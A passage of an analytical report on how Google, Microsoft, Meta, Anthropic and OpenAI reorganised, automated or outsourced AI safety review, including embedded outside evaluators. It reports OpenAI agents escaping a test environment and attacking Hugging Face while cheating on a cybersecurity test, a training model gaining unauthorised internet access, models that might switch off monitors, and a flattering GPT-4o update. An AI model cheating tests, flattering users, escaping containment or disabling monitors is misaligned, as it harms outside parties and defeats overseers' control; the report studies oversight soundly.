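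Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the move put the staff at the centre of trust and safety work that was already part of product reviews, and would help the company extend their work. That is reasonable, because an optional review covers fewer products than one built into every launch. But Gabriel declined to say how Google would handle the team's reviews from then on, and some of Dave's sources said their managers hadn't told them either. For at least a few weeks, some employees close to the process didn't know who would check projects against the AI principles, so a product team that wanted to launch in February 2024 may have had nobody obvious to ask.

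In 2023 Google merged two research laboratories to form Google DeepMind, whose Responsibility and Safety Council took over ethical reviews of models such as Gemini. The Responsible Innovation team still had its 30 people at that point, but it had lost its most important reviews, those of Google's most advanced models.

In April 2024 Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it would move the responsible-AI teams in its research division to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where it said it was investing more in testing.

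### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025. Fortune pointed out that the company had by then made a commitment to the Biden administration, in July 2023, in addition to its Seoul commitment. The eventual card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety testing "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. In August, British lawmakers wrote to Google about the delay. They wanted it to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable (Fortune, 2025).

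The definition matters because a company can call a model experimental, let the public use it for weeks, and say the real release hasn't happened yet. Under the lawmakers' definition, a safety report would be due when users first get access.

The model came out about a year after the reorganisation, but the link between the two is weak. A late report doesn't show that the tests were late or poor, and DeepMind was already responsible for reviewing Gemini before the Responsible Innovation team split. Other companies behaved similarly that spring. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability).

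This suggests that competition played a part, but it doesn't rule out the reorganisations as a cause. Meta was also on Bove's list of companies that had cut ethics staff. A useful comparison would need a developer under the same pressure that had not cut or reorganised its safety staff.

### How Google reviews releases now

By February 2026, Google's review system looked stricter on paper than the one it replaced. Besides the Launch Review forum and the central risk experts, Google described launch software for reviewing applications systematically and several forums for particular kinds of application. If this description is accurate, review no longer depends on a product team deciding to ask, and coverage has improved since 2023. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of its parent company's board, which advises on long-term risks. A specialist group, the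 Content Adversarial Red Team, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

The Launch Review forum has authority over new models, but it belongs to DeepMind, which builds them. The Responsible Innovation team was in a different division from the people whose work it judged. Google may therefore have made review more compulsory but less independent, and the net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

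In late August 2026 Google changed the arrangement again: about 90 people on DeepMind's AI responsibility team would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) had announced changes at DeepMind earlier in August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

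Some of the 90 employees feared they would lose their independence and their access to Gemini's developers, and so would no longer know which questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google said the change brought its responsibility teams closer together and made them better able to inform the safety of its models.

The move made the team more independent of launch deadlines, because global affairs doesn't build models, but its members evidently had a different threat in mind. A division that deals with governments has its own reasons to dislike an embarrassing finding, and a tester who can't follow a model's development may test for the wrong thing. Google had justified the 2024 move by closeness to the people who build models, and this one by closeness to other responsibility teams. Both kinds of closeness help, but it is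 hard for one team to have both.

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and restrict who could use it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has sections on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and testing by outsiders.

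This counts against the idea that Google stopped caring about safety after it moved its safety staff. But it is not good evidence that the move did no harm, because much of the testing presumably took place while the team was still in DeepMind. The first major model that Google develops entirely under the new arrangement will be a better test.

### Headcount and authority

| Change | Staff affected | Jobs lost | Power to stop a release |
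|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2022 | Team cut to about 7, from a peak of about 30 | Most people moved to other jobs | Apparently none before or after |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | About 7 | The whole team | Stayed with the Office of Responsible AI and executives |
| Google, January 2024 | About 30 | Apparently none | The team had it, and Google did not say who would inherit it |
| Google, September 2026 | About 90 | None reported | DeepMind's forum approved models as of February 2026 |

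Only about seven people in the table clearly lost their jobs, far fewer than headlines about cuts suggest. The rest got new managers, and some got new duties. To judge whether review weakened, a reader would therefore need to know what the moved staff could still see and decide.

Microsoft seems to have lost advice but kept its formal controls. The image generator gives reason to doubt that the old arrangement worked well, since the team raised the problem and, by its members' account, didn't get the fixes it asked for. Rehiring 30 people with the same powers would have produced more advice, and perhaps better products where managers were willing to listen, but it wouldn't have changed who made the decision.

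The effect of Google's changes is harder to judge because authority moved separately from staff. The Responsible Innovation team had the clearest record of stopping releases at either company, and splitting it up probably mattered more than the absence of layoffs suggests. However, Google now describes its review as compulsory, where it was once largely optional, so some risky projects that the old team never saw would presumably reach a reviewer today. It is less certain that the reviewer would stop them, particularly if the project is a flagship model and the people approving it work for the laboratory that made it.

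## Can product teams, software or outside evaluators replace a dedicated team?

A company that shrinks or moves its responsible-AI team usually says that somebody else will do the work. At Microsoft and Google, that mostly meant other employees. Meta has handed much of the work to software. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. None of these replacements finds all the faults that a dedicated team would, though each finds some that the team would miss.

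### Meta automates its reviews

In 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative-AI products.

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's "privacy and integrity reviews", which checked whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. In May of that year, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The plan covered important updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people can share content. According to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments*, it also covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

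Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", to speed up decision-making, and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". Products in the European Union would keep a separate review process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*.

Both descriptions can be true if about nine in ten of Meta's decisions are low-risk. That is plausible for a company that makes many small changes, since a new button and a chatbot for teenagers might each count as one assessment. A list of what falls in the other 10% would therefore be more informative than the 90% figure. It is odd, though, for a plan limited to low risks to include AI safety and young people.

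Job cuts followed at Meta in October 2025. Shibu's (2025) *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* reports that the company didn't give a number, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cites press reports of more than 100. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process" and needed fewer people. The cuts affected managers of product risk programmes, among others, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

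Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that week, so it may have wanted a smaller workforce in any case. Still, Protti was unusually direct in telling Meta's risk staff that technology had made some of their jobs unnecessary. Microsoft and Google said that others would continue their reviewers' work.

Consistency is a good reason to automate reviews. Two human reviewers can set different requirements for the same feature, and product teams soon learn which reviewer they prefer. Speed can also help safety, because teams have less reason to avoid a review that takes minutes. Human review may add little protection when one person approves dozens of routine changes a week.

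### What automated review catches and misses

Under Meta's system, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks the AI has identified and the requirements the feature must meet before launch. The team then self-certifies that it has met those requirements.

Suppose the imaginary recruiting company buys a system like this. The product manager answers that her feature reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The software classifies this as an employment decision that uses personal data and lists three requirements: delete applications after a year, test whether names affect the ranking, and inform applicants that a model is involved. She ticks a box for each requirement and launches the feature.

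The software is good at catching known risks and forgotten steps. It doesn't skip questions, and it applies the same requirements to every project, including those senior managers favour. If the launch system also blocks any release that lacks a review decision, it will catch teams that never ask for a review. Google's old, largely optional reviews had no such safeguard.

Its weakest point is the questionnaire, where the manager can still write that her feature "summarises applications". A human reviewer might ask who reads the summaries and what those readers do next. A language model could be designed to ask the same questions, but it would still depend on her answers unless it could also inspect the code or use the product.

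Some faults appear only when somebody tries to break the feature. Nobody in this process hides white text in a CV to test the feature, and nobody notices that applicants with a career gap drop several places, because no question mentions career gaps. Self-certification can also omit how much testing was done. For example, "We tested whether names affect the ranking" could describe ten pairs of applications or a thousand.

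Software also repeats the mistakes in a company's rules, a criticism the privacy advocacy group EPIC makes in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*. An automated review would approve any chatbot that obeyed a bad rule. A human reviewer might do so too, but could at least complain about the rule. EPIC's example is that Meta's chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors, and the company changed the chatbots' limits only after news reports. This isn't good evidence against automation, since people were doing most of Meta's reviews until around that time and presumably hadn't prevented the problem.

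Meta has said that language models are beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". That may well be right, but it matters most for routine cases that a written policy already covers, and noticing when a product raises a question that no policy covers is a different skill.

Automation could let the invented company, which has 600 launches a year, cut its reviewers from 30 to three. If software handles 540 launches, people can still spend 80 hours on each of the 60 riskiest, or 4,800 hours in total. No risky launch gets less attention than before, as long as the software picks the right 60. But if 3% of the other 540 are dangerous, about 16 dangerous products are released each year without human review.

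A company could measure how well automated approvals match human judgment by picking 50 at random, giving each to a human reviewer for 16 hours, and publishing how often the reviewer would have refused. This would take about half of one reviewer's working year. Reporters have described Meta's plan and its job cuts, but without such a figure outsiders can't tell whether Meta's reviews got worse, stayed the same or improved.

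### Reviewers inside product teams

In a 2023 reorganisation, Meta moved responsible-AI staff into the teams building its generative-AI products. This can improve safety review because embedded reviewers are present during design, when their advice can still shape the product.

At the recruiting company, an embedded reviewer would hear in the second week that the engineers plan to train the model on managers' past hiring decisions. A central reviewer might learn this from a form ten weeks later. The embedded reviewer would also know which test results looked strange and which engineer was worried about them.

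A safety reviewer on the product team works for the manager who has to meet the launch date. That manager writes her performance review and can ask her to help fix bugs in the last month before launch, when she is most needed for the safety review. Even if the manager is scrupulous, the reviewer has spent months helping to build the product and may find it hard to see it as an outsider would.

A reviewer embedded in a product team is also more isolated than one on a central team. A central reviewer who has seen hidden text manipulate a customer-service tool will test the recruiting tool for the same weakness, but an embedded reviewer may never have heard of it. The embedded reviewer's job is also easier to cut without public notice. Closing an ethics team makes the news, but cutting ten people from a product group, including its only reviewer, probably doesn't.

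Most of these drawbacks come from the reporting line, which a company can change without relocating reviewers. A reviewer could sit with the engineers while a central office sets her pay and rules on her objections. The product manager would lose some control over his own staff, which may be why companies tend to describe where reviewers sit in more detail than who decides their promotions. The interviews with ethics staff support early involvement fairly well but offer little evidence on which reporting line works best.

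### Outside evaluators before the pledges

Outside evaluators don't report to a product manager. The best known in AI is METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do and how dangerous they might be.

For several years, outside evaluators mainly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other things.

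Outside evaluators have since gained more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text in which those models reason before answering. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose.

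The time given to outside evaluators has varied a great deal. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, spent two months reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic gave it the unedited report, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 follow-up questions, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

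The investigation of OpenAI's worst known incident was much more hurried. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves described this limitation.

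### Anthropic's pledge

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during and after training. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

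In October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with the outside evaluator METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic said it withholds the design because evaluators also work with its competitors and could accidentally leak it, but that it would share details relevant to a risk.

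Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in a few defined categories. 春夏冬 noted that Anthropic has the final say on what belongs in them. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Readers would then know that METR disagreed, but they couldn't judge who was right.

METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report five days after the announcement. The work had begun earlier, under stricter terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

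The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this criticism to appear. However, the reviewers worked only from an internal report, so we can't tell from their review what METR can find with an employee's access.

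Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access, which gives an evaluator only what a narrow investigation needs and requires Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

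Anthropic says that the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with several contributors. Neither source of funding exists yet, and the company is discussing trials in which nonprofits would cover their own costs.

### OpenAI's pledge

In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before findings come out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company's tests are poor, which nobody could use in an attack.

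On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research gives its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Time and staff | Access | Main limits on publishing |
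|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can remove information in defined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, data and periods, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence to publish what staff tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs | Nothing on internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |

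Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request to see more. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits pre-release review, because a model is internal-only until the company releases it. If Transluce found something alarming in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee, but the public would not learn of it before the launch.

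Apollo's rule on staff conversations is also awkward. If an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds its own evidence, perhaps in the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding makes it look bad, but it can withhold some of the evidence on security or commercial grounds.

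Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

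METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. It will choose its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the programme as a whole and considered the assessors credible.

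He also concluded that it does not fulfil Altman's promise, and the terms support his conclusion. Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator. OpenAI has so far offered narrower pilots, though these may lead to something better, since Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027. The pilots probably do satisfy the much looser White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

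### What outsiders can stop

Outside evaluators can embarrass a company, but the company still decides whether to release. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. He also argued that METR has too few staff and that they are too close socially to the people they evaluate. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

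Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings after Gyges wrote in mid-September, so METR now has more freedom to publish than it did then. His point about authority still applies, because the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Outside evaluators also examine only a few risks. Apollo's six people will have about 4,000 working hours over four months, enough for some 50 of the two-week reviews in the invented example. They will spend those hours testing whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers. This work is important and a product reviewer could hardly do it, but the team won't check whether a recruiting tool marks down applicants for career gaps. A few dozen evaluators also could not examine the many small changes that Meta has handed to software for review.

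Outside evaluators also depend on a firm's employees. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", which is hard for evaluators who see only what they think to request. Evaluators also need employees to answer their questions, find the right data and make the changes they recommend. Tomek Korbak was one of the people doing this at OpenAI, as the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues in October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Korbak and one of the others believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

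## What do the reorganisations at OpenAI show?

OpenAI's outside evaluators depend on the company's own safety staff, which OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised. Between May 2024 and February 2026, it closed three teams that worked on the dangers of AI or on the company's promise to develop it safely. In July 2026, it put its safety staff under a research executive. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this.

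OpenAI's reviews don't appear to have got worse with each reorganisation. The company was hurrying its tests before it closed the first of these teams, and it made its most cautious decisions, including one to hold back a new model, after the latest changes.

### Three closures and a merger

At the end of 2023, three groups at OpenAI worked on AI safety, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. Safety Systems dealt with current products such as GPT-4. Superalignment studied how to control extremely powerful systems that did not yet exist. Preparedness, which OpenAI had set up that October, tested the company's most advanced unreleased models for dangerous abilities. The group's head, Aleksander Madry, said it would rate models low, medium, high or critical for several kinds of risk, and OpenAI planned to release only those rated medium or low.

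OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. Less than a year earlier it had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, but Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said the team had struggled to get enough. He resigned in the same week as his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* repeated the remark after the Preparedness report two years later.

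When Miles Brundage, the head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, the company closed the team and spread its members across other groups. The team had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean systems that can do most human work. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any of its rivals was ready.

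OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI described the team's job as helping employees and the public understand the company's mission. The company reassigned the six or seven members and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. He had left the company by August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

These closures reduced research and advice at OpenAI more than they reduced the number of reviewers. Mission Alignment seems to have done almost no work on product risks, so it only loosely fits the definition of a responsible-AI team. As far as outsiders know, none of the three teams could stop a release.

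The merger of July 2026 affected the people who review models. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His work had included tests for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader once before, less than two years earlier.

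The merger formally made reviewers less independent, because their most senior manager is now responsible for research as well as safety. It may also have given them more influence, because Glaese can change a training run herself, whereas ethics staff at other companies often had to persuade a manager who had no duty to listen to them.

Senior staff outside safety also left OpenAI or changed jobs. ETV Bharat listed the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and several others, and reported that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. A safety leader's exit may therefore reflect general turnover and be weak evidence of how the company treats safety.

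### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biological risks and cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarised the report on 17 August and added OpenAI's reply the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A company spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research) all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

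Despite the denial, the two accounts agree that the work continues and that senior people divide it by subject. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* referred to staff cuts. Adnkronos reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI and turned to the implications of self-improving AI.

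The dispute is over whether these people still make up one team. Engadget reports that OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" ahead of selling shares to the public, after Sam Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests". That description implies that something changed, but OpenAI could have moved some of the staff and kept a smaller team under the old name. A list of the team's members and their managers in June and in September would settle most of the dispute.

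Splitting safety review between groups could weaken it because the risks overlap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, which could leave OpenAI unable to track all the other risks. For example, the biology group might decide that a model is safe to release because monitors will catch anyone who asks it for help with a pathogen. That conclusion would be wrong if the cybersecurity group had just found that the model can switch off monitors. A single team would probably notice the conflict, but two groups with separate managers and deadlines might miss it. Both groups report to Jain, however, so she could compare their results.

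Constantin objected that no single team now has a complete view. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does see all the results, but its members are leaders with other work, and they depend on reports that specialists write for them.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. Scandinaro reportedly took up his new subject about two months later. If the next edition no longer lists a Head of Preparedness, or OpenAI leaves the post empty, the Financial Times report will look more accurate than the denial.

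### Hurried tests in 2024 and 2025

The best-known hurried safety review at OpenAI happened while all three of its original safety groups still existed. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week that spring. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners on safety but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

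GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, a few days before news broke that Superalignment had closed, so the closure can't have caused the short tests. Preparedness ran those tests, not Superalignment. Preparedness was a dedicated team, seven months old, with published rules and the chief executive's public support, but it still had to fit its work around a launch date that others had set. Leike complained about "shiny products" the same week, so the same commercial pressure could well have shortened the tests and driven him out.

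In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, where they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. At that pace, a one-week review would have missed them. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

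A few days later OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which explains how shorter tests were meant to work. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated "scalable evaluations", which measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. For example, the evaluations for biological weapons test how well a model helps with each stage, from the idea to the weapon's release. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, add evidence at intervals or when the advisory group asks for them. OpenAI said it adopted this approach because it now releases better models more often. The framework also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous testing.

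Relying on automated tests is a sensible way to spread limited staff, as long as the tests are good. A group that once spent six months on one model can spend only one month on each of six. But a model might score below the danger level on every automated test and still have a dangerous ability that none of them measures. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem by treating the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It added in its 2026 governance framework that it had treated some models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

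Two teams had closed by April 2025, but the closures are unlikely to have shortened the tests, since neither team had tested models before release. The number of launches and competition from other developers explain the change better.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter users. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. In early May it published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

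Part of the cause was a training signal OpenAI had added, based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the company believed the new signal had weakened another that kept flattery in check.

The review could have caught the problem. The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. But some of the expert testers who talk to a model before launch had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had also discussed flattery as a risk, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

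The decision to launch is easier to understand because the testers' warning was vague. They disliked the tone and style but did not name flattery as the danger. Those discussing the launch had to weigh the testers' impressions against numbers, a situation that many ethics staff have also described to researchers. OpenAI later promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch even when it can't measure them well and the trial figures look good.

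More staff in Preparedness probably wouldn't have improved the review of the update that made ChatGPT more agreeable. The team's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework because the risk didn't fit its criteria, and said it would study users' emotional well-being separately. The update was very unlikely to reach a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks, so OpenAI had little reason to send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The people who did review it had concerns, but OpenAI released it anyway.

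### Stricter decisions after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some work in which its models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it announced a pause in internal work on a new model, Astra, until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

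On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the attack, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had by then paused two weeks of the training that prepares models for release, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported Glaese as saying that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the new requirements were met.

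About six weeks after taking over the merged research and safety group, Glaese was defending a halt to research. That weakens the argument that a research executive will always put research first. However, OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, and almost any manager would have slowed down after that. A halt after a near miss unknown outside the company would be better evidence of her independence.

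OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI began to release it to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

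Astra's Critical rating doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI broke its 2023 rule of releasing only models rated medium or low, because the ratings now measure something different. The old system scored a model after OpenAI had added its safeguards, while the current one rates what the model could do without them. OpenAI replaced the old method in 2025 because it considered it flawed to rerun the same tests on a model with safeguards. The release decision now depends much more on a judgement about whether the safeguards work.

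OpenAI also came close to breaking a newer rule. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused many Astra projects, though apparently not all, and *Path to Astra* described the safeguards it thought necessary. A generous reader would accept this, since the company hadn't yet confirmed that it rated Astra Critical when it imposed the pause. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still rewriting it. Within a few weeks, the company was writing the standard, judging Astra against it and preparing to sell Astra.

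A second escape followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

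That is the clearest public case of OpenAI stopping a release for safety reasons, but it doesn't show who insisted. Reviewers may have objected and won, or executives may have decided on their own that another escape would be worse than a late launch. Waiting also did OpenAI fairly little harm, because it was already selling a new flagship model.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that nobody should continue a large reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documents. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called the proposal an aspiration and admitted that matching that rigour for AI models would be hard, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

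OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model's life from research through use inside the company to public release. Models in training no longer get live internet access. IT之家 reported that a "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without each research team having to build its own off switch. The risk rises again once employees use a model, because they may give it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. OpenAI said it then relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring. It accepted that its new requirements would delay releases.

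All this is the company's own description. The outside assessors it let in the same week will focus on training and internal use, according to Mowshowitz, so they may be able to check some of the description.

### What the dates rule out

| Date | Team changes | Tests, releases and training |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes | GPT-4o comes out days earlier, after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks |
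| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closes | |
| April 2025 | | Reports of tests lasting days; flattering update to GPT-4o |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closes | |
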